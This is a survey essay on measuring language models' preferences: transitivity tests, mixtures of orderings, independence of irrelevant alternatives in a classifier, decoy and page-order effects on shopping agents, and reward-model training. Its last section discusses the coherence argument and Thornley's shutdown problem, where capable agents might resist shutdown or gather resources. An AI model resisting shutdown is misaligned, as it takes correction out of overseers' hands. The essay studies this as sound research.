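A starling may change its choice because it has eaten, and a household may change its choice because it has pears left over. Researchers can rule out such causes when they test a language model, because they can start each trial from the same blank state and ask the same question hundreds of times. But a language model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next word (or piece of a word) and drawing one at random, so it may choose A over B in one trial and B over A in the next.

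Researchers therefore measure a model's preferences as probabilities. They show the model two items, require it to pick one, and repeat the question many times. P(A, B) is the share of trials in which it picks A over B. "The model prefers A to B" then means only that P(A, B) is more than one half.

### One utility plus noise

The simplest account of such data gives each item a single score. In the Bradley-Terry model, an item with score θ has strength e^θ, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

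P(A, B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)).

Thurstone's model instead adds a separate random error to each score and picks the item with the higher total. In both models, the probability of picking an item depends only on the gap between the two scores.

Suppose A beats B with odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C with the same odds. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A beats C with odds of 9 to 4, or about 69% of the time. If we ask each of the three questions once, the answers will form a cycle about 22% of the time. If we ask each question a thousand times, the majority answers will almost certainly give the ranking A, B, C. Under Bradley-Terry, every cycle is due to chance and would disappear with enough trials.

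In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted a Thurstone model to language models' choices between pairs of options. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, summarises them as finding that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility. But a single utility function can be fitted to any set of choices, even cyclic ones, and a fit that is good overall can still leave errors with a pattern that independent noise wouldn't produce.

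### Jokes, cities and runaway cars

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such a pattern. They tested seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of items in four sets of 50:

- jokes, where it had to pick the funnier one;
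- people in the path of a runaway car, where it had to pick the one to sacrifice;
- American cities, where it had to pick the more populous one;
- radioactive isotopes, where it had to pick the one with the longer half-life.

A set of 50 items has 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. They labelled the items with random letters, in case a model favoured the letter A.

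The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any single utility function with independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this, because the utility gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or the gap between B and C.

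To apply the test, Chawla and colleagues ranked the 50 items by their average win rate and measured how far, on average, each triple fell short of the condition. Some shortfall is inevitable with a limited number of trials. So they fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' win rates into a probability, simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it, and checked whether the real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones. (Gaps in win rates only approximate gaps in utility, so the test doesn't quite cover every possible single utility.)

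They report that the model's choices failed in nearly all cases when all the trials were pooled, and that every model failed on every task within each fixed combination of wording and order (p < 0.01). Their appendix gives detailed results only for the second claim, and these don't fully match it. The results cover 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, omitting Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives, and the accompanying note gives only p ≤ 0.05 for all the tests. Still, in each of the 27, the shortfall exceeded the simulated average under all eight conditions, so the wording and order can't fully explain the failures.

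The excess varies a great deal. For Qwen 3.6 35B on cities it was 0.02 percentage points per triple, too small to notice in use, while for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas it was about nine points. OLMo is the smallest of the seven models and had the largest excess on all four tasks, which fits the claim that coherence improves with scale. But Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest model, had almost as large an excess on the moral dilemmas, at just under nine points.

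A chooser can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. Suppose she always picks contract A over A − $20, the same contract with a $20 charge, but only slightly favors either one over contract B. She picks A over B in 55% of trials and A − $20 over B in 54%. Because she always picks A over A − $20, the test requires her to pick A over B every time. She fails it badly, yet her majority choices rank A first, A − $20 second and B third. Chawla and colleagues do report a real cycle. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

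### Several consistent orderings

Chawla and colleagues think a model's answers may come from several preference orderings, each free of cycles. Developers train these models on text by millions of people with incompatible values, then adjust them using the judgments of many annotators, so each answer may reflect one of many points of view. The researchers call this a "parliament of thoughts", though they claim only that the choices look as if they came from such a mixture.

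The simplest example is a single model that reproduces the majority-rule cycle. Suppose that in each trial it draws one of the voters' three rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B) with probability one third. Then P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(C, A) are all two thirds, and running more trials will not remove the cycle.

Chawla and colleagues present this as an alternative to random utility models, by which they mean a single score plus independent noise. The term also has a wider sense, which covers any model where each choice maximises a utility drawn from a fixed probability distribution, including a mixture of orderings.

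They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with some chance of answering at random. To summarise the result, they computed an effective number of orderings, which is 2 if two orderings have equal weight but only about 1.4 if their weights are 90% and 10%. These are their estimates for four of the models:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
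| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that didn't converge well.)

The highest figures are the least reliable. When the researchers tested their method on artificial data generated from known mixtures, it recovered the orderings less well with five components, the most it could find. It also did badly when there were many similar orderings or when most answers were random.

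Sometimes the orderings are easy to interpret. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's ordering, while the second, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. For cities, the orderings look more like mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities by size in two components and 41st in the main one. Denver's size is a factual question, so the same statistical pattern can come from confusion about a fact rather than from plural values.

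The mixture generally predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues say the gains on jokes and cities were small because a single ordering nearly suffices there, but this is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of 4.86 for OLMo on cities.

A bigger gap in the explanation is that for eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the estimated number of orderings is 1.00, yet the earlier test found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in all eight. The clearest example is OLMo on half-lives, with an excess of almost eight points. A single Bradley-Terry component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, even with random answers mixed in, so something other than a mixture must be causing the violations. Chawla and colleagues mention one candidate, noise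 that is correlated across comparisons, and concede that they can't separate it from multiple orderings. The chooser who is torn between contracts A and B shows how such noise might work, since whatever tips her towards A in a given trial would also tip her towards A − $20.

### What choices between pairs can rule out

A mixture of orderings can't produce just any set of probabilities. An ordering can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, because if it puts A above B and B above C, it can't put C above A. Averaging over the orderings gives

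P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

The three equally likely rankings reach this limit exactly, with three probabilities of two thirds. A higher sum would show that no fixed mixture of consistent orderings can be responsible:

| P(A, B), P(B, C), P(C, A) | Sum | One utility plus independent noise | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 31% | 1.51 | Possible | Possible |
| 67%, 67%, 67% | 2.00 | Impossible | Possible |
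| 90%, 90%, 90% | 2.70 | Impossible | Impossible |

If there are at most five items, passing this test on every triple guarantees that some mixture fits. Larger sets must meet further conditions, so preferences over 50 items could pass on every triple and still not come from a mixture.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a mixture is the right explanation. Suppose the coffee drinker follows her cycle in 30% of trials and picks a cup at random in the rest. Each step of the cycle then has a probability of 0.65, and the three probabilities sum to 1.95. Her preferences are cyclic by construction, but a mixture of consistent orderings fits her choices perfectly.

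We also can't always work out from pairwise choices which orderings are in the mixture. If a model ranks A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, every pair comes out at 50%, as it would if the model tossed a coin. The test can rule out a mixture only if the weights stay the same for every pair. If each pair can have its own mixture, we can explain any probabilities, much as Broome could remove any cycle by describing each option together with its alternative.

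In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) applied the sum test to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The gambles came from experiments on people. One set ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. People sometimes choose the larger prize when the chances of winning are close and the better chance when the chances are far apart, which produces a cycle like the coffee drinker's.

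Song and colleagues collected 60,000 choices using five sets of gambles, six ways of writing the chances and prizes, and ten random seeds. They tested the sum condition and, separately, whether the majority choices contained a cycle. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, three probabilities of two thirds satisfy the sum condition but form a majority cycle. Of 600 statistical comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all for model versions that Meta had tuned for conversation.

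These models did much better than Chawla and colleagues' models, but the two results are compatible. The sum condition and the ban on majority cycles both allow many patterns that violate strong stochastic transitivity. Each set also had only five gambles, which differed in two respects, and a model that is consistent about such a simple trade-off can still be inconsistent about which of 50 people to run over.

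### Cycles without luck

Researchers can read the scores from which an open-weight model computes its answer probabilities, so they don't have to estimate those probabilities from repeated answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for seven open-weight models and used repeated answers for most of their tests on five commercial models. Each model chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter.

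The scores within a single question can't form a cycle, because each possible answer gets one number. A cycle can arise only across questions, when an investment's score depends on which option it is compared with. So a cycle in a model's pairwise scores is a kind of menu dependence.

Buchanan and Foster took the triples in which a model preferred A to B and B to C, and counted how often it also preferred A to C. The share ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for four of the twelve models. (In their text, they overlook Haiku and give the minimum as 95.7%.) Qwen 3 8B's share was 95.7%, so about one in 23 of these triples formed a cycle. Sampling noise can't explain Qwen's cycles, because the researchers read its scores directly. It could explain some of Haiku's, because Haiku's answers were sampled.

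Buchanan and Foster averaged each comparison over both orders of presentation before looking for cycles. Some models' choices depend heavily on position. When they offered Gemma 4 31B two identical investments, it put practically all its probability on one of the two answer letters. The model's cycles might therefore be more or less frequent if each pair were shown in only one order.

Whether a model's choices are noisy also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into drawing each word. At temperature zero, the program always gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose a model answers with one letter and has a two-thirds probability of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. At temperature zero it will make those three choices every time, so its choices will be cyclic without any noise, even if the probabilities came from a mixture of points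 of view that each rank the options consistently.

### Models as judges

Cycles cause practical trouble when developers use a language model as a judge to decide which of two answers to a question is better. According to Chawla and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that such judges have non-transitive preferences, so a ranking depends on which baseline the developer compares everything with. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If C is the baseline, B ranks above A because B beats C and A loses to C, even though the judge prefers A when it compares A and B directly.

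The cycles also matter for training, because developers often use a judge's comparisons to teach another model to produce high-scoring answers. This assumes that a single score can represent the comparisons. One remedy is to have the judge assess each answer on several criteria separately, which would remove the cycles if they came only from combining the criteria. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, found that separate assessment reduces the inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it, so some of it seems to arise within single criteria.

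Another remedy is to mix answers instead of looking for a single best one. If each of A, B and C beats the next in the cycle two thirds of the time, a model that always gives A will lose to one that always gives C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time will win half its comparisons against any opponent. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to several criteria by training a model to do well on whichever criterion is currently its weakest.

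### Has anyone run the pump?

All these experiments infer a cycle from separate choices. To run a money pump, someone would have to offer a model actual swaps and charge for them, and clear reports of such an experiment are hard to find. Andrews writes that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found models' intransitive orderings directly exploitable by money pumps, but that finding may not have involved any trades, since one can construct a pump on paper from recorded preferences.

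Other studies come close. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test in which a model chooses between pairs of resources in a made-up problem. The researchers look for cycles in its choices, then ask whether it wants to change its preferences to remove them. This is closer to how a resolute chooser avoids a money pump than to the pump itself. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports the long-known pattern of preference reversal in 25,920 queries to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its illustration, a model advises an imaginary small business to first call the customer with an 80% chance of a $300 job, but puts a higher price on the one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The higher price is reasonable, since the second customer is worth $280 on average and the first $240. Calling one customer first doesn't mean giving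 up the other, so this example may contain no conflict.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that no experiment is needed, because any program that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences and be open to a money pump. Programs that draw their answers at random will certainly produce a cycle now and then. But so will a person whose choices follow a single utility function with some noise, and we wouldn't normally call her preferences cyclic.

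A real trading experiment would face the same difficulty, because a dealer can make money from noise alone. Suppose he makes 300 offers, each for a small fee that doesn't affect the model's choices, and always offers the item that comes next in the cycle. A cyclic model that accepts each offer with probability two thirds will pay about 200 times. A model that accepts half the offers at random will pay about 150 times, although it has no preferences to exploit. To tell them apart, the experimenter could offer the swaps in the opposite direction. The random model would again pay about 150 times, but the cyclic model would pay only about 100 times.

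The result would also depend on whether the offers came in one conversation. If a model draws an ordering at the start and keeps to it, it will pay for at most two trades and stop when it has its favourite of the three items. If it draws a new ordering for every offer, the dealer can keep collecting payments. Chawla and colleagues asked each question separately, so their data fit both possibilities.

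A model's choices between pairs of options may not reliably predict what it would do in a sequence of trades. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) measured models' preferences with standard economic questionnaires and then had the models play resource-sharing games. The questionnaires didn't consistently predict how the models played, but behaviour in one game helped to predict behaviour in another. A sequence of trades is more like a game than a questionnaire, since each offer depends on the last.

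## What happens to a model's choices when options are added?

A language model that ranks three cups of coffee A > B > C half the time and C > B > A the other half will choose each cup in any pair half the time, just as a model that picks at random would. The two models' choices differ when all three cups are offered. The random model takes B a third of the time, but the other model never takes it, because neither of its rankings puts B first.

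Adding options can reveal menu dependence even in a model whose choices between pairs fit a single ranking perfectly. To detect it, we need to know what should stay the same when options are added.

### Fixed odds and the blue bus

R. Duncan Luce proposed a strict answer in 1959. Each option X has a fixed strength v(X), and the probability of choosing it from a menu S is its share of the total strength on that menu:

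P(A | S) = v(A) / Σ v(X), where the sum covers every X in S.

Suppose a model chooses each option with probability proportional to its strength. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, the model chooses A 60% of the time. Adding C, with strength 5, changes the probabilities to 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for C, but the odds of A to B are still 3 to 2. In probabilistic choice, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

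Sensible people can violate Luce's rule as a group. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds blue buses that are otherwise identical. Luce's rule keeps the odds of car to red bus at 1 to 1, so it predicts that a third of the commuters will drive, a third will take a red bus and a third a blue one. A sixth of the commuters would therefore switch from driving to taking the bus. A far more likely result is that half will still drive and the bus passengers will split evenly between the colours. The odds of car to red bus then become 2 to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about whether to drive or take the bus. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960.

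Regularity, which the starlings seemed to violate, is the weaker condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. The commuters satisfy it because they choose the red bus less often and the car as often as before. Luce's rule implies regularity, since a new option always increases the total strength on the menu. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on how shops should choose their stock, notes that economists commonly view regularity as the weakest form of rational choice.

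Every random utility model, including any fixed mixture of orderings, satisfies regularity. If an ordering puts x above both y and z, it also puts x above y. So in every trial where the chooser would take x from all three, she would also take it from {x, y}. Suppose that adding z raises x's share from 50% to 60%. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) uses a similar example to show that a mixture could produce the increase only if one of its choice patterns had a negative weight. Here the chooser would have to take x from the pair and z from the larger menu in −10% of trials.

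A breach of regularity doesn't prove that a chooser's ranking has changed, though. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a chooser who ranks y above x and x above z on every menu. She picks x in 20% of trials when the options are x and y, but in 30% when z is added, because she follows her ranking less reliably on a longer menu.

### A classifier with up to 255 options

The most detailed test of fixed odds concerns Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that entered early access in September 2026, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026). Jev reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option rather than a written answer.

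Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, registered their hypotheses in advance and sent Jev 299,463 requests. Most of the texts were messages that Jev had to sort by what the customer wanted, and the rest were news stories. For each text, the researchers first offered only the right label and the most tempting wrong one. They then added a third option, which could be:

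- a label from an unrelated field, such as a news topic for a message to a bank;
- a random label from the same field;
- a label similar to the right one;
- a label similar to the wrong one;
- a paraphrase of the wrong one.

The researchers presented the options in every order and compared averages over matched orders, so a tendency to favour the first option can't explain the results. Because Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, they also repeated the requests and subtracted the variation that repetition alone produced.

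In the two main sets of messages, adding one option shifted the odds between the original labels by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. These are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large shifts. A nat is one unit on the natural-log scale, so a shift of one nat multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.72, and a shift of 0.2 nats by about 1.22. If a label starts at 70%, a shift of 0.3 nats moves it to about 63% or 76%.

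Even adding an unrelated news topic moved the odds by at least 0.20 nats, although Jev gave that topic no more than 0.1% of the probability. Jev's decisions were affected less. Its top choice for the bank messages changed in 5 to 6% of cases when the new option wasn't a paraphrase, and in 15% when it was. The shifts in odds come only from the texts, about a quarter of the total, where both original labels were serious candidates.

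The shifts grew as the list got longer. When unrelated labels were added as padding, the shifts reached 0.68 nats at 32 options and 1.02 nats at 255, the most options Jev accepts. A shift of one nat would move a label's probability from 70% down to 46% or up to 86%. Accuracy fell less, from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255.

### What the paraphrase did

Adding the paraphrase of the wrong label changed the odds most, but a good classifier's odds should change in this case. Before the researchers added it, the right label had an average probability of 0.656 and the wrong one about 0.344. If the paraphrase were as strong as the original wording, Luce's rule would give the right label 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.344 + 0.344), or about 0.49. If the paraphrase instead drew only from the original wording, as a blue bus draws riders only from a red bus, the right label would keep its 0.656 and the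 two wordings would share the rest.

| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Blue bus | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

Jev's choices came much closer to the blue bus example, in which a duplicate splits the original option's probability evenly and leaves the other options unchanged. The right label lost less than two percentage points, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability that the two wordings shared, instead of half.

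These averages satisfy regularity, since both original labels became less likely. But the results for unrelated topics suggest that regularity fails for at least some individual texts, because one of the original labels must gain if the odds between them shift while the added topic takes almost no probability. Suppose the right label starts at 0.656, and an unrelated topic shifts the odds in that label's favour by 0.2 nats while taking only about 0.001 of the probability. The right label then rises to about 0.70. If the odds shift the other way, the wrong label rises instead. Rajput and colleagues leave a direct test of regularity to future work.

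### Scoring each option alone

Jev's probabilities are closer to opinions than to preferences, and a separate argument for fixed odds applies to opinions. Suppose exactly one label on the list is right, and "lost card" is twice as likely as "forgotten PIN". Adding "politics" to the list shouldn't change that ratio unless its presence is evidence about the message. The argument doesn't apply to adding the paraphrase, because the paraphrase and the original label can both be right.

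TypeSafe says that Jev's answers to multiple-choice questions are relative to the options, while its answers to yes/no questions are absolute. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether the two kinds of answer agree when the question states that exactly one of three labels applies. The two probabilities for a given label differed by 0.09 on average, and the yes/no probabilities of the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of 1. Someone who treated such numbers as fair betting odds could accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money overall. Jev still did better than Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.293 for Qwen when the researchers read its probabilities from the first word of its answer.

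Rajput and colleagues made the scores almost independent of the menu by asking a separate yes/no question about each option. Adding options then shifted the ratios by no more than 0.02 nats. But choosing the option with the highest score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev compare the options. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% instead of 84.9%.

A smaller model, Kev-4B, always scores options separately, and its odds barely moved when the researchers added one. On the texts where both original labels were plausible, it was at first slightly more accurate than Jev, at 74.7% compared with 72.9%. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, Kev-4B's accuracy fell to 57.8% and Jev's to 62.7%, so the model with nearly fixed odds was worse at sorting messages from a long list. Kev-4B also gave the right label less probability when a paraphrase of the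 wrong one was added, much as Luce's rule predicts for the blue bus. According to *Typed Decision Models*, TypeSafe suggests handling long lists by scoring the options separately first and then making an explicit choice.

The study provides little evidence about agents with goals, because Jev has no stake in how it sorts a message. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev's step-by-step choices of actions in five text games, but each situation came with a reference action, so this too was a test of finding the right answer. Rajput and colleagues examined only one version of Jev, and they relied on the language model Claude to draft the paraphrases and check a sample of the similar labels. They work at a company, AltSlate Labs, and don't say in their paper who funded the work or whether they have ties to TypeSafe. An independent team could check the results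 cheaply, since the main run cost $6.79.

### Investments, job candidates and roads

A choice between investments is more like a preference, because the right answer depends on how much risk one wants to take. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two investments and then added a third that was worse than both, with a lower expected return and more risk. They corrected for the order of the options and scored each comparison by

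2 / (1 + e^|D|),

where D is the shift in nats. A score of 1 means that the odds between the original investments didn't change. The average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.50. If every comparison had shifted by the same amount, these scores would correspond to about 0.16, 2.7, 1.7 and 1.1 nats.

Most of these shifts are much larger than Jev's, but they may matter less. A model that goes from choosing an investment 99.99% of the time to 99.9% has shifted by 2.3 nats and scores 0.18, although its choice changes in only about one trial in a thousand. The score therefore penalises decisive models. Buchanan and Foster estimate that Gemma 4 responds about forty times as strongly as Llama 3.1 8B to the same difference in value, which probably explains some of the gap between them. This can't explain the whole gap,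 because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is almost as responsive as Gemma 4 and scored 0.80. Sampling noise would also lower the commercial models' scores.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models rank options fairly consistently but vary in how strongly they prefer one to another, so a third option changes the choice only when a model is nearly indifferent. They also say that the models with the strongest position bias were the most sensitive to the added option, but their figures don't show this clearly. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the score above and the score for treating identical investments alike is about 0.24. For example, Gemma 2 9B did well at treating identical investments alike (0.80) but badly when a third was added (0.33).

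Psychologists usually test regularity by adding a decoy. Suppose one job candidate has more experience and another has better test scores. The decoy is a third candidate with slightly less experience and lower scores than the first, but more experience than the second. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding such a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option that beats it in every respect, which is called the attraction effect.

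Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found the attraction effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the models played recruiters, even when the models were warned about decoys. The decoy's gender, which should have been irrelevant, could make the effect stronger. The effect also depended on how good the decoy was, and GPT-4 did not show it in one of the first tests, which used mechanical engineers. GPT-4 also showed the compromise effect, tending to favour a candidate whose qualifications lay between those of the other two. Both models are now several generations old.

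*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) simulates traffic in which a language model guides drivers' choices between a slower free road and a faster toll road. The simulation then adds a third road that costs slightly more than the toll road and takes about four minutes longer. Only 2% of drivers use it, but the toll road's share rises from 69% to 74%. In another version, that share rises from 55% to 66%.

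Both results appear to violate regularity. But travel times in the simulation depend on how many drivers choose each road, and those choices change over many rounds, so the toll road may not have been quite the same option after the third road opened. A clean test would keep travel times fixed.

### Shopping agents and the order of the page

A shop that wants to influence an AI shopping agent can add a decoy, but it can also rearrange the page. Most experiments with shopping agents have studied the second kind of manipulation:

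- In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), one set of about 3,950 choices gave a coefficient of 1.9 for an "Overall Pick" badge. If we read this as a change in log-odds, the badge multiplied a product's odds by almost seven. In a later set, the top row had an advantage of about 1.9 to 1, which fell to 1.5 to 1 when the researchers told the agent to ignore position.
- *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) includes a small experiment with three products at a time. Being first on the list lowered a product's chances by 16 to 37 percentage points across six models, including GPT-5. Having the highest rating raised them by 74 to 98 points.
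- Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested leading models with defaults, suggestions and highlighted information.

These are effects of order and presentation. They show that a seller can influence what an agent buys, but not that the agent's ranking of two products depends on which others are offered. An experimenter can easily mistake one for the other, because adding a product to the top of a page also moves the others down. Separating them requires comparing each menu in every order, as Rajput and colleagues did. They found that the effect of a label's content can depend on its position. A label similar to the wrong one shifted the odds by 0.18 nats on average when it came first and by 0.10 when it came last.

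An agent's choice might also depend on how the shopper words her request. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes a dataset of 140,000 trials in which models choose between a standard and a more expensive version of a product. The experimenters varied the context, for example by saying that the buyer wanted to replace an old product or to upgrade it. They designed these cues to leave the products' usefulness unchanged. But a shopper who says she wants an upgrade gives her assistant a reason to choose the better version, so an assistant that chooses it isn't necessarily biased.

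### How training can assume fixed odds

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which gives every answer a score based on people's choices between answers. The standard method assumes that people choose by Luce's rule, where an answer's strength is e raised to its score. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption can lead to rewarding answers that most people like less.

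In their experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer informative answers and 30% prefer short ones. If each question comes with one answer of each kind, the reward model correctly learns to score the informative answers higher. But if each question comes with one short answer and three informative ones, the short answer wins 30% of the time, while the informative answers split the other 70% and win about 23% each. A reward model that assumes fixed odds then scores the short answer highest. In this simple case, the error occurs whenever fewer than three quarters of the annotators prefer informative answers.

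Xu and colleagues say the problem is less pronounced when developers use only pairs of answers, the most common method. But even then, an added option can change the result. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard training on two answers, R and B, favoured B, the majority's choice. After the researchers added a third answer, G, the trained model gave R almost every time.

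For example, 55% of annotators might rank the answers B, R, G, while the other 45% rank them R, G, B. A majority prefers B to R, and nobody puts G first. But R wins all its comparisons with G, while B beats G in only 55% of theirs. Averaged over both opponents, R wins 72.5% of its comparisons and B wins 55%, so a model that has to give each answer a single score gives R the highest. A method that selects an answer, or a mixture of answers, that no majority would replace still picks B.

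The reward model never violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because it gives each answer the same score regardless of what else is on the list. Its scores are coherent, but they misrepresent what the annotators want.

### What would show incoherence?

Some of the shifts in these experiments may be sensible responses to information, because a label's meaning can depend on the labels around it. "Lost card" might cover a stolen card when nothing else on the list does, but not once "stolen card" is added. So Jev may have good reason to give the wrong label less probability when a similar one is added. It is much harder to see how a news topic could be relevant to a message to a bank. Rajput and colleagues suggest that each option's score depends on the others because Jev processes the whole list together, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the shift caused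 by an unrelated topic is a processing error, like the interference between odours in the worms' neurons.

A chooser with a stable ranking can also violate regularity if she doesn't notice every option. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes someone who notices some options at random, is reminded of others by the ones she has noticed, and chooses the best one she has in mind. Suppose she prefers x to y and always notices y, but notices x only half the time. She chooses x in 50% of trials. Now add a worse option, z, which she also notices half the time, independently of x, and which always reminds her of x. She now has x in mind, and so chooses it, in 75% of trials, although her preferences haven't changed.

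Showing z as sold out would have the same effect. Valkanova and Yordanov found a similar but less consistent effect in the hiring decisions, where an unavailable candidate could still affect the choice. This is a reason not to treat every decoy effect as a change in preference, though it doesn't show that language models overlook options as people do.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a model nested menus with the options in every order and telling it that a random draw had picked the extra option, so its presence carried no information. The model could also be asked to assess every option before choosing. If it then usually took x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, menu order and overlooked options would be unlikely causes. Charging the model a small fee to switch whenever z appeared or disappeared would then test whether it cares enough about the difference to pay.

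## Must capable artificial agents have coherent preferences?

Today's language models may rank options in a circle, but many AI safety researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect more capable agents to lose such inconsistencies because they are costly. This reasoning is known as the coherence argument, and it has two premises:

1. Unless an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, it will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off by its own preferences than another strategy it could have followed.
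2. Sufficiently capable agents won't follow dominated strategies.

If both are true, sufficiently capable agents will choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

The claim that capable artificial agents will have coherent preferences is a prediction, while Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. An agent could keep irrational preferences forever because nothing made it change them. Training could also remove a preference cycle that was not irrational.

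Katja Grace, who works on AI risk, has described coherence as a pressure on agents, which is a weaker claim than that they must end up coherent. But she has also asked why an agent should respond to that pressure by becoming more coherent. Suppose an agent is willing to trade an apple for $1 in either direction, and also for $2 in either direction. It can then lose a dollar by selling an apple for $1 and buying it back for $2. The loss looks bad if we consider only the agent's preference for more money, but the agent was content with both trades. Grace asks why it should revise its preferences about apples to fit its preference about money, and not the other way round.

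The prediction matters for safety because it may be hard to shut down an agent that maximises expected utility. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a way to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He hopes to do this by giving the agent incomplete preferences. If capable agents always ended up with complete preferences, this plan would fail.

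### What the theorems assume

Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the first premise. People most often cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. An agent that violates an axiom can't be represented in this way, but we need a separate argument to show that it will lose money.

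Other theorems concern losses, but they don't show that capable agents must have coherent preferences. Dutch book arguments show that people with certain degrees of belief will accept bets that are sure to lose, but these arguments don't restrict preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

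Money-pump arguments are the natural way to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, but they rely on premises such as separability, which one can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. His upfront pump against cycles uses only strict preferences, so it doesn't need that assumption. An agent with preferential gaps and no cycles is therefore the most promising candidate for an agent that avoids dominated strategies without maximising expected utility.

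The AI researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo have raised a different problem, that the conclusion may exclude very little. If an agent can have preferences over whole histories, even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. To predict that an agent will gather resources or resist shutdown, we also need to know what its preferences are about.

### The apple and the orange

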